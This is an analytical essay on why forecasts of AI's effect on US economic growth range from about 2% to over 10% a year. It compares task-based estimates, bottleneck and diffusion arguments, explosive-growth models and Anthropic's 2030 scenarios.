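Ageing and trade wars would slow the economy whether AI progresses slowly or rapidly. This helps explain why economists expect only 2.0% growth with slow progress, but not why they expect rapid progress to add only 1.3 percentage points. A shrinking workforce should matter less when AI can do most jobs, which is a reason to expect a larger gap between the scenarios.

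The risk of catastrophe also explains little about the typical forecast. One superforecaster put the chance of human extinction at 40% if AGI is developed, and thought AGI was more likely than not by 2050. But the same person forecast 3.84% growth for 2025–2029, well above the median. More generally, Karger and colleagues found that respondents with low growth forecasts wrote less about such risks than those with high forecasts, and more about political and economic headwinds.

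The argument from past growth is stronger. Charles Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article on AI and the economy's future, notes that US GDP per person has grown steadily at about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that time without lifting growth far above 2% for long. Perhaps the economy needs a new technology as important as these every few decades just to keep growing at its usual rate, and AI is the next one.

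People who expect much faster growth look at a longer history. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, when growth accelerated greatly. Whether forecasters look at 150 years of history or several thousand can matter more than any fact about AI. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), an essay by a sceptic, suggests that the two camps remain far apart, even when they have incentives to find common ground, because they start from different beliefs. The 2% trend comes from technologies that still needed people to operate them, so it is weaker evidence about machines that don't. The case for modest growth therefore has to rest mainly on how AI would affect the economy.

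### Adding up the tasks

A common way to estimate AI's effect is to treat the economy as a long list of tasks and ask how much cheaper AI makes each one. For small changes,

productivity gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving.

If AI cuts costs by 10% in tasks that make up a fifth of the economy, the same workers and machines can produce about 2% more in total.

Acemoglu's 2024 estimate combines the 20% of US tasks exposed to AI and the 23% of those that firms would automate with two further inputs. In experiments with early chatbots, AI reduced labour costs by an average of 27%, and labour made up about 53.5% of the cost of the tasks in question. This gives

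- share of the economy affected: 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%
- average cost saving: 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%
- productivity gain: 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66%.

Spread over ten years, 0.66% is about 0.07 percentage points a year.

The inputs are multiplied together, so moderate changes to several of them can change the result greatly. Suppose that 45% of tasks are exposed, firms automate half of them, and the average saving is 31%. Each input is only a little more than twice Acemoglu's, but the gain is 0.45 × 0.50 × 0.31 = 7%, or about 0.7 points a year. These inputs are hypothetical, but the result is close to the 0.68 points that Aghion and Bunel calculated with the same formula.

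The share of exposed tasks is especially open to interpretation. In a widely used rating that Karger and colleagues describe, a task is directly exposed if a chatbot could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Many more tasks qualify if one includes those that need additional software built around the chatbot, as Aghion and Bunel did. They also noted that the gains would probably be temporary unless AI automated the production of new ideas as well.

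More recent calculations allow for AI to improve and spread. Brothers Judd Blog's *SUBTRACTING LABOR AND ENERGY COSTS…* (2026) reproduces a summary of a working paper by Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron, who think other models give too much weight to what AI can do now. They model how fast AI spreads and how much of each job it can eventually reach, and predict about $2 trillion of extra output in the long run, or roughly 6% of current US GDP. The Anthropic model by Korinek and colleagues also divides jobs into tasks. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* compares GDP in each of that model's scenarios with what it would be without AI.

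| Calculation | Total gain | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% (TFP) | Ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | About 7% (TFP) | Ten years |
| Verschuere and Cameron | About 6% (output) | Long run |
| Anthropic, "modest" | 1.6% (GDP) | By 2030 |
| Anthropic, "substantial" | 8.3% (GDP) | By 2030 |
| Anthropic, "extreme" | 32.4% (GDP) | By 2030 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some show TFP and others output or GDP. Still, even Anthropic's mildest scenario has a larger effect by 2030 than Acemoglu expected over a decade.

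How much these totals add to annual growth depends on how long the gains take. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) argues that AI could at best double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the US economy, and that this would raise total output by "only 20 percent". That gain would add about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth if it took 20 years, but 3.7 points if it took five, which would bring US growth to around 6%.

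The 20% is also uncertain because it depends on people buying twice as much law and banking. If they bought the same amount, half of the workers in those industries could move to other work, and total output would rise by only about 11%.

The median economist in the survey expects output after five years to be 6.5% higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. By the same formula, AI could produce that difference by halving costs in just 13% of the economy (0.13 × 0.5 = 0.065). The comparison is rough, because investment and employment would change too. But AI in the rapid scenario outperforms people at most tasks, so the typical economist must expect either that most of that ability will go unused in 2029 or that it will cut costs by much less than half.

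### Bottlenecks

The task formula assumes that each task keeps its share of the economy. But when AI makes some tasks extremely cheap, their share shrinks, and the tasks AI can't do begin to limit total output.

Imagine an economy of 100 workers, where half do office work and half care for people. Everyone wants the two services in equal amounts. AI then makes office work nearly free, and the 50 office workers retrain as carers. The economy can now provide twice as much care, and AI supplies twice as much office work to match. Output has doubled, but further improvements in AI can't raise it again because no office workers are left to retrain. If the office workers couldn't become carers, output would not rise at all.

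The next table shows the same change happening gradually, with AI halving the labour needed for office work every year. Workers move to care as soon as they are no longer needed in offices, and prices follow labour costs.

| Year | Labour needed for the original output | Growth that year | Share of spending on office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 workers | – | 50% |
| 1 | 75 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 62.5 | 20% | 20% |
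| 3 | 56.3 | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 53.1 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 51.6 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Growth falls from 33% in the first year to 3% in the fifth, even though AI improves just as fast. People use more office work every year, but it becomes so cheap that they spend almost all their money on care. Office work ends up as only 3% of spending, so further improvements in it add little to overall growth.

Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why services such as live music become relatively more expensive as factories become more efficient. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI. They showed that growth can remain steady even when machines do nearly everything, and that bottlenecks in research can also prevent explosive growth.

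Something similar has happened before. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that makers of farm machinery account for a tiny part of the economy, although their products replaced most farm labour. Computers have improved far more than almost anything else over the past 50 years, yet they too make up only a small fraction of spending.

Of course, people don't want office work and care in exactly fixed proportions. If one becomes much cheaper, they will use more of it and somewhat less of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 when proportions are fixed and 1 when people adjust so much that each type of work keeps its share of spending. If AI makes some tasks completely free and the others still receive a share s of the original spending, then for any σ below 1 output can grow by at most a factor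 of

(1 / s)^(1 / (1 − σ)).

| | AI does half of the work (s = 0.5) | AI does 80% of the work (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 2 times | 5 times |
| σ = 0.5 | 4 times | 25 times |
| σ = 1 | No limit | No limit |

Two forecasters can therefore agree about what AI will do, but if one expects tight bottlenecks and the other expects loose ones, their estimates of how rich it will make the country can differ by a factor of several. The question is hard to settle with data because no one has seen prices for half of all work fall close to zero.

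In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. The main benefit of automating a task is therefore that machines keep getting better at it. But the tasks still done by people improve slowly and act as weak links, holding back everything that depends on them. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a response to their paper, Jones and Tonetti estimate that AI would make output only 4% higher by 2040, which is less than 0.3 percentage points a year, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

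Optimists have two good replies. The first is that bottlenecks limit how much AI can raise output before it takes over more tasks, but not how quickly output reaches that limit. In the example with fixed proportions, output nearly doubles in five years, even though humans still do half of the economy's tasks entirely themselves. A doubling spread over 15 years would still add about 4.7 percentage points to annual growth. Bottlenecks alone therefore can't explain a growth forecast of 3.3%. A forecaster must also expect AI to spread slowly, or to take over much less than half of the work.

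The other reply is that AI won't stop at half of tasks. Epoch AI found that growth above 30% in GATE, its model of AI automation, requires AI to do about 50–70% of tasks. The model's default setting for bottlenecks corresponds to σ = 0.61, but growth usually accelerated dramatically even when bottlenecks were much tighter. Epoch AI considers the model's early growth implausibly fast, so this result shows that bottlenecks don't rule out explosive growth, not that such growth is likely.

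Jones is between the two. He thinks that weak links will delay the effects of AI, perhaps by decades, but that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of them. His argument supports low forecasts much better for 2025–2029 than for 2045–2049.

### How long new technologies take to spread

Many respondents compared AI with electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose quickly in the following decade. One economist in the survey wrote that the median manufacturer took 50 years to switch.

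The delay came from having to redesign factories as well as build power lines. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so machines had to be close to the shafts. Factories that replaced the engine with one large electric motor gained little. They gained much more by giving each machine its own small motor and arranging the building around the flow of work, which often required a new building and managers who knew how to run it.

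Computers followed a similar path. The first microprocessor went on sale in 1971 and the IBM PC in 1981. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth finally rose in the second half of the 1990s, and the boom faded within about a decade.

A delay of this kind can turn a large gain into modest growth. Suppose AI eventually makes the economy 50% larger than it would otherwise have been. If the gain takes 40 years, it adds 1.0 percentage point to annual growth. If it takes ten, it adds 4.1 points. With growth of 2% a year without AI, two economists who agree on the size of the eventual gain could forecast growth of 3% and 6% because they disagree about how long it will take.

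Faster adoption also ends the boom sooner. One economist wrote that growth in 2045–2050 would be much lower if firms finished adopting AI by 2045 than if they adopted it during those years. Another expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 whatever happens before 2030. These arguments help explain why the economists' median forecast for the rapid scenario barely rises between the survey's two periods.

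Early evidence doesn't show how quickly AI will affect the economy. Karger and colleagues cite a US study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, and a Danish study that found similar falls but no strong link to whether the workers' employers had adopted AI. Other researchers found little change in the overall mix of occupations. As of March 2026, AI's effects were too small or too recent to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations.

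AI can spread more easily than electricity did. People can use it through computers and internet connections they already have, and a company can release a new model to customers worldwide in a single day. An economist who forecast 3% growth expected AI to spread faster than earlier technologies because most firms can rent computing power instead of building their own infrastructure.

But the history of electricity suggests that infrastructure was only part of the delay. A hospital that can buy access to an excellent AI doctor in an afternoon may still need years to decide who is liable for mistakes, connect the AI to patients' records, and reorganise its staff's work.

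AI might help with the reorganisation itself and so speed it up, which electric motors never did for factories, and this seems to be the best reason to doubt the comparison. In the rapid scenario, AI can run a publishing house or film studio as well as a very good chief executive, so presumably it can also plan the hospital's transition. New firms could start with AI and have nothing to reorganise. But they would need time to win customers from old firms, and regulators, unions and voters don't have to move as fast as AI. A delay of 30 or 40 years looks too long for industries with little regulation, but even a five-year delay would keep most of the gains out of the 2025–2029 figures.

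### Electricity, construction and robots

AI also needs physical equipment, such as power plants and robots, that one economist noted would "need to be built first". Karger and colleagues estimate that AI used about 1% of US electricity in 2024, and cite a forecast by Epoch AI that the share could reach about 10% by 2030. If total consumption stayed the same, AI's electricity use would grow roughly tenfold in six years, or 47% a year.

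The construction itself adds to GDP, so these limits don't simply lower growth. A superforecaster wrote that spending on AI infrastructure had lifted growth in 2025 but would probably not continue without clearer gains in productivity. AI policy professionals mentioned an investment bubble more often than any other group. The Korea Times puts the cost of the AI build-out at $2.4 trillion and warns that a crash would hurt retirement savings and consumer confidence. It also predicts that data centres will raise energy prices, which would push up inflation and interest rates. In that case, AI could become much more capable while the economy spent part of the decade in recession.

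Optimists expect robots to remove many of these limits. If robots can build power plants, more robots and the factories that make them, a shortage of construction workers would no longer matter. Robots would also weaken the argument about bottlenecks, because they could work in the industries that The Korea Times expects AI to affect least, including construction, hospitality and care for the elderly. One economist in the survey listed household care robots among the most transformative possibilities, because an ageing population will need more carers and care work depends heavily on immigrants.

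This argument is much stronger for 2050 than for 2030. AI is furthest from the rapid scenario in robotics, and robots have to be manufactured and delivered before they can do anything. Land, minerals and permits would also remain scarce for longer than labour. Even an economist who expected 4% growth by 2030 thought that natural resources, politics and how much people can consume would limit sustainable growth to about 20% a year.

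### What GDP misses

Some respondents expected AI to be more useful than the GDP figures would suggest. One reason is that statisticians don't count some of what firms invest in. Suppose a company with 100 employees has ten of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Measured output falls by about 10%, although the ten have created something valuable. When the redesign starts to work, output rises without any recorded investment, so productivity growth is overstated. Economists call this pattern of low and then high measured productivity the productivity J-curve.

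One economist in the survey estimated how much the J-curve would matter. TFP growth has historically been about 0.45 times labour productivity growth. Using a model by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the economist lowered this ratio to 0.40 until 2030 and raised it to 0.50 by 2050. If labour productivity grows by 3% a year, TFP growth would be 1.2% until 2030 and 1.5% by 2050, compared with 1.35% at the historical ratio. The J-curve can therefore explain a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point, but not the difference between 3% and 10% growth.

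GDP also leaves out things that people don't pay for. If someone uses a free chatbot to understand a contract instead of hiring a lawyer, she gets the advice, but GDP no longer includes the lawyer's fee. Philip Trammell, an economist who also worked on the survey, argues that statisticians could in principle fix the usual problems, such as free goods, work at home and better health. He still thinks future GDP growth and prosperity are less closely connected than many people believe.

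One respondent even argued that AI could reduce GDP by making services such as medical diagnosis cheaper. This is mostly wrong for real GDP. If doctors make the same number of diagnoses at half the price, an accurate price index adjusts for the lower price, so real output stays the same. Cheaper diagnoses do get less weight in later growth figures, which is another example of the Baumol effect.

The survey asked about official GDP, which doesn't measure every benefit of AI. Someone who expects AI to transform medicine and give everyone a free tutor can therefore still reasonably forecast 3% growth.

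### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas, who combine many of these arguments, expect single-digit growth but accept that standard theory allows explosive growth. In a textbook model, each additional machine is less useful than the last because there are too few workers to operate it. If machines can replace the workers, this limit disappears, and the model produces double-digit growth with some seemingly reasonable numbers.

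They argue that growth will reach double digits in reality only if five assumptions all hold.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| AI automates work quickly throughout the economy | Some firms or industries adopt it slowly |
| People keep spending heavily on what AI automates | Spending moves to human services, scarce materials or jobs too messy to automate fully |
| Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it | People who lose their jobs can't afford it, so firms don't invest |
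| AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value | Attacks disrupt businesses or force them to limit their use of AI |
| AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively | Ideas become harder to find, or experiments remain slow |

The assumption about spending is the bottleneck argument, but Imas adds a bottleneck that better robots can't remove. In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel's interview about the economics of AGI, Imas describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. A robot might dance perfectly, but some audiences would still pay to see a human ballerina. As everything else became cheap, this sector could take up a growing share of people's spending.

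Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, doubts that people serving one another could ever be a large part of an advanced economy, because machines would be building factories and doing research, and most of that work would not need people. His objection is strongest if the owners of AI keep reinvesting their income in more machines instead of spending it on human services such as ballet. GDP includes investment, so it could grow very fast even if consumers wanted mainly human services.

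A shortage of buyers could cause a deep recession, but it seems unlikely to hold growth down for 15 years. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay on Imas's blog, discusses an older argument by the writer Martin Ford that an economy based on mass production must decline after full automation because workers are also the customers. But when workers lose their jobs, the income from production goes to the owners of AI, land and other capital, who can spend it, invest it or pay it in taxes that support everyone else. Demand would fall only if these owners tried to save much more than firms wanted to invest, and central banks and governments would try to counter the resulting recession.

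Research is a more serious problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* reports that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, because new ideas keep getting harder to find. A single large increase in the number of researchers would therefore speed up growth only temporarily.

AI could keep adding researchers by running more copies of itself, but those copies would still need resources for experiments. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, not short of researchers. A member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team guessed that ten times more computing power would make the programme about five times faster. Researchers in biology and engineering also have to wait for cells to grow and materials to wear out. Forecasts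 of explosive growth rest mainly on models in which AI overcomes these limits and accelerates its own improvement.

Requiring five assumptions to hold at once can overstate how unlikely double-digit growth is. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 33% of the time. But the assumptions are closely connected, which raises the chance that all five hold. For example, AI that could automate most jobs within ten years could probably do much of the research too. An assumption can also fail only partly, so that people shift some of their spending to human services and growth is 11% instead of 15%. And all five may not be necessary. In the textbook model, growth can take off because machines replace workers, even if research doesn't become explosive.

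Moll and Imas also argue that people should think about income levels before growth rates, and this argument is harder to answer. Growth of 16.6% a year would make the country ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Many people who find 15% growth plausible would probably hesitate to predict that the average family will have ten times its present income by 2041.

Moll and Imas consider 4–5% growth a much better baseline for the next 10–15 years, and have bet money against growth of 15% or more. The survey's economists expected slower growth than this even in the rapid scenario, although Moll and Imas's baseline mostly covers the years between the survey's two periods, when a boom in adoption could peak. The five assumptions are reasons to doubt 10% growth, but they don't show that 4–5% is more likely than 3% or 7%. Those figures depend mainly on how long firms take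 to reorganise around AI, and a difference of a few years would move a forecast from one to another.

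## Why do others expect growth of 10% a year or more?

People who forecast double-digit growth think AI could end the shortage of workers, which has always limited how fast an economy can grow. They expect this to happen through two feedback loops, in which each gain leads to the next. In one, firms build machines that replace workers and use the extra output to build more machines. In the other, AI does research that improves technology, including AI itself.

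### Machines that replace workers

A standard formula for an economy's output is

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3,

where Y is output, A is technology, L is the number of workers and K is capital, such as machines and buildings. If firms double their capital but not their workers, output rises by only 23%, because 2^0.3 = 1.23. The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds only 23%. Eventually almost all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines, and the economy can grow only through better technology or more workers.

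This changes if AI systems and robots can do the work, because firms can then buy labour as well as machines. Doubling both doubles output, which also doubles the money available for the next round of investment. Growth no longer fades but settles at a steady rate:

growth = saving rate × (output ÷ value of all machines and AI workers) − depreciation.

Depreciation is the share of machines and AI workers that wears out each year. When AI workers are cheaper, each dollar invested produces more output, and the economy grows faster.

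Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, used US figures to calculate how cheap AI workers would have to be. Ignoring depreciation, they found that growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than

(saving rate)^(10/7) × $150,000.

They estimated the cost from the computing power of the human brain. Enough computing power to match one brain cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. At that cost, a saving rate of 20%, which is normal for a Western country, would be just enough for 30% growth. The next table applies the same formula to other costs, with the saving rate still at 20%.

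| Cost of one AI worker | Growth per year, before depreciation |
|---|---|
| $1,500 | 150% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $115,000 | 7% |
| $150,000 | 6% |

The $115,000 row adds a $100,000 industrial robot to each AI worker, which Erdil and Besiroglu left out of their calculation. The last row assumes the brain does ten times as much computation as their best guess, which is within the range of expert estimates. Depreciation matters just as much. If chips and other machines lost 30% of their value a year, growth in the $15,000 row would fall to about zero. Erdil and Besiroglu say that a saving rate of 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached, would bring growth back to 30%.

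They also expect computing power to halve in price about every 2.5 years, which would make it 16 times cheaper after a decade. But they estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. Both points make the argument more convincing for the late 2030s than for 2030.

In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions, even if people still did all the research. Automating research would speed up this rise in growth but might not be enough to cause it alone.

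"Fully" matters because any tasks left to people can become bottlenecks. Machines have historically taken over only about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, according to slides by Jones and Tonetti (2026). At that pace, they would need 34 years to take over half of what people still do, and 114 years for 90%. The estimate is rough, since Jones and Tonetti made it with ChatGPT's research tool and call the measurement "heroic". To take over half of the remaining tasks within ten years, AI would have to automate them more than three times as fast as machines have in the past.

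### AI that does research

Better technology lets the economy produce more from the same workers and machines. But new ideas get harder to find, so research has diminishing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that 1% more research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 0.32%.

Suppose that output rises by 1%, and that the economy spends 1% more on research and on every input it can build more of. Let β be the percentage by which those extra inputs raise output. Together with the better technology, they raise output by another

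β + 0.32 percent.

If this is more than 1%, each round is larger than the last and growth accelerates. If it is less, the effect dies away.

| | β | Gain in the next round | Gain after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | 0.30 | 0.62% | 0.09% |
| Threshold | 0.68 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Machines can do everything | 1.00 | 1.32% | 4.0% |

The top row helps explain why modern economies have grown steadily rather than explosively. Production needs more than machines and buildings, and investment can't create more people. In the bottom row, investment can increase every input. The real economy would fall somewhere in between, because it also needs land and other inputs that nobody can make more of. Growth would accelerate only if those inputs accounted for less than about a third of production.

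How quickly growth accelerates depends on how long research takes to pay off. If it takes 20 years, growth will accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice by 2030. Forecasts of a quick acceleration therefore usually start with research on AI software, where experiments can be fast and the results improve the AI doing the research.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several fields of research in which advances in each field speed up the others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. In a simple simulation, they fully automate software research and 5% of the research in other fields, and within six years the model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite. Real growth can't be infinite, so the result means growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. They find that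 bottlenecks don't prevent this acceleration if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

The simulation's six years start once software research is fully automated, which has not happened yet. AI agents still struggle with open-ended research.

A more general objection is that growth models may not work so far outside historical experience. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who calculates that ten years of 20% growth would equal about 90 years of normal progress. The last time the world made that much progress, it went from covered wagons to rocket ships. Economists leave out of their models whatever hardly matters at 2% growth, but some of those things could matter a great deal at 20%. This is a good reason to distrust both exact predictions of explosive growth and claims, based on the same models, that it can't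 happen.

### What could prevent explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine reasons why the world economy might not grow explosively. The table lists five, with the probability they assign to each one preventing such growth.

| Objection | Their answer | Would it prevent explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The rules would have to hold worldwide for decades while AI got cheaper | Unlikely |
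| Land, energy or capital runs short | Cities could cover far more land, and sunlight supplies about 1,000 times the energy people use | Unlikely |
| Some tasks take much longer to automate | The delay would probably be at most 30–40 years, and the last tasks would remove the last bottlenecks | Unlikely |
| People can't get AI to behave reliably, so they keep making key decisions themselves | This works only if many tasks stay with people and bottlenecks are tight | Unlikely |
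| Research is harder than expected | AI workers could still multiply without better technology | Very unlikely |

Even if each of the five objections had only a 15% chance of preventing explosive growth, there would be a 56% chance that at least one did, assuming they were independent. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against this calculation because several of the objections depend on how tight bottlenecks are, so they would tend to be right or wrong together. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at "about even", but caution against high confidence in that number.

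The even odds are the combined chance that widespread automation happens and that explosive growth follows. If they thought widespread automation had a 75% chance, for example, they would have to give explosive growth a two-thirds chance once automation was widespread. They report that an earlier review by Tom Davidson gave explosive growth this century only a 30% chance even if AI became sufficiently advanced.

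Their answer on regulation is persuasive for the world but less so for the United States. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, which spread despite international efforts to stop them, rather than nuclear power, which many countries restricted successfully. They also point out that from the 1780s to the 1840s England tried to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving, and largely failed. But American hospitals, courts and building departments could slow US growth without any international agreement. A ten-year delay would rule out rapid growth by 2030, though it would hardly affect a forecast for 2100.

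On investment, those who expect rapid growth note that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, so 30% would only require doubling the fastest pace on record. But China was catching up with countries that had already invented the technology it needed, while the United States would have to invent and build at the same time.

Growth could reach 10% a year even if some of the objections in the table are right, because an objection to 30% growth doesn't always apply to 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of output rising ten-thousandfold over 80 years, which is too slow to count as explosive but still averages about 12% a year.

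### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

These arguments don't depend on a date, but Korinek and colleagues ask what AI could do to the US economy by 2030. They wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic. They thank outside economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, for comments on a draft.

The size of AI's effect in their model depends mainly on three inputs: how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much more productive it makes them. For small changes,

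TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × share of tasks AI can affect × share of those done with AI × gain per task.

In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. The 0.6 is labour's share of income. The 0.45 is the gain per task as a natural logarithm, equivalent to 57% higher productivity.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
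| Share of tasks AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per task | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's tasks done without a worker | 50–90% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated one | 0–0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The tasks are those that people did in 2024. The model doesn't include advanced robots, so AI directly affects only cognitive jobs, such as management, sales and office work. These jobs employ 62% of workers, so the 30% in the extreme scenario is almost half of all cognitive work.

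Korinek and colleagues based the 14% on how people used Anthropic's Claude at work in late 2025. They gave half weight to tasks where Claude only assisted, so the figure may be too low. For the 10%, they started from a government survey in which 18% of firms used AI, then lowered that figure because those firms used AI for only some of their work. Their 2030 values are assumptions. The range for the tasks AI can affect comes from earlier ratings of what language models could do, and the usage figures take into account how slowly past technologies spread.

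Each of the three main inputs is 2.5 to 3 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Because the inputs are multiplied together, AI's direct contribution to productivity is 20 times as large. The share of tasks done without a worker doesn't change this contribution, but it affects how much capital firms need and whether workers or owners receive the gains.

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
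|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average yearly growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Capital, compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
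| Workers' share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The row for average growth follows from the model's GDP levels and allows comparison with the main survey's forecasts. Even the extreme scenario averages less than 10% a year over the five years, because growth speeds up mostly after 2027 and reaches 15.4% only in the last year. The substantial scenario's 3.7% matches the AI experts' median forecast for rapid AI progress in the main survey, although AI in that scenario can do only half of knowledge work and has no robots. The typical AI expert therefore seems to expect either much slower adoption or much smaller gains from each use than in the extreme scenario.

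By a rough calculation with the model's equations, GDP would be about 11% higher than without AI if AI became as capable and autonomous as in the extreme scenario but people used it for only 20% of the tasks it could affect, as in the modest scenario. That gain is a third of the one in the extreme scenario.

The extreme scenario also requires AI's share of all tasks to rise from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years, doubling about every nine and a half months. Anthropic reports that some of the economists who reviewed the work considered this scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data.

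Korinek and colleagues say that nobody can yet rule out any of the three scenarios, and they give no probabilities. Peter McCrory, a co-author, told Axios that the scenarios were "not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

### Where the 15% comes from

Most of the growth in the extreme scenario comes from the first feedback loop. In 2030, TFP is 13.4% higher than it would be without AI, but GDP is 32.4% higher, mainly because firms have built more capital to do the automated work. Research contributes very little. The stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger, because research funding grows only in line with GDP and takes decades to have its full effect.

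In the model, new ideas also don't make AI better at automating tasks. The authors set AI's future progress by assumption, including any progress from AI improving itself. Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, let research speed up further research and got a singularity in six years. Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers, so the difference in results comes from what each model includes and need not reflect a disagreement between economists.

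Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of AI's effect on research is probably a lower bound, and more than one reviewer thought they might be underestimating how much AI could accelerate technology. If so, growth could keep accelerating after 2030. Without a stronger feedback loop between AI and research, growth would probably slow once AI had taken over most cognitive work and physical work became the bottleneck.

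### If capital or wages behave differently

The authors tested two assumptions that they could not measure well. One is the elasticity of capital supply, which is the percentage increase in the capital that savers and investors provide when the price of renting it rises by 1%. The authors mainly use a value of 3, which is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would suggest. They chose it because automated office work relies heavily on computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and firms can build in a year or two.

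| Extreme scenario, compared with no AI | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 3 | Elasticity 6 | Unlimited capital at today's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Average wage | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |

With scarce capital, GDP still grows much faster than normal, but the owners of capital receive so much of the gain that the average wage falls. Average annual GDP growth over 2025–2029 ranges from about 6% at the lowest elasticity to 9.6% with unlimited capital.

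The other test varies how quickly wages in cognitive jobs fall when AI reduces the demand for workers. If wages adjust immediately, they end up 42% below the level without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages adjust very slowly, they end up 2.8% above that level, and 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed. GDP varies much less, ending up 29% to 37% higher than without AI. Given the assumptions about AI, the prediction of high growth therefore depends fairly little on how the labour market reacts.

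Workers would not automatically share in the growth. In the main version of the extreme scenario, GDP is a third larger than without AI, but total labour income is almost the same. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers worth about 9% of GDP could restore the lost income of cognitive workers. They leave out one of Moll and Imas's reasons to doubt double-digit growth, which is that people without work might buy less and so slow the economy.

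### What US adults expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long workers who lost their jobs to AI would need to find work in a new occupation.

The median respondent expected AI to master six of the eight tasks by 2030 but thought people would use it for only 40% of what it could do. Of the respondents, 52% thought AI would be able to run a small online business by then, and 39% expected it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Another 40% said it would never make one.

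The researchers estimated GDP by entering the answers of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions into the model. Respondents didn't forecast GDP themselves. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher in 2030 than without AI and growth of 5.3% that year. For a quarter of these people, the model gave growth of about 10% or more.

This is much more optimistic than the public's direct forecasts. An 8.6% gain implies average growth of about 3.7% a year over 2025–2029, while the public's median forecast in the main survey was 2.4%. The surveys took place at least five months apart and had different respondents, but AI's progress in 2026 probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Many people may expect AI to become very useful without working out what that would mean for GDP. The model may also overstate the growth their expectations imply, since it leaves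 out recessions and financial crises.

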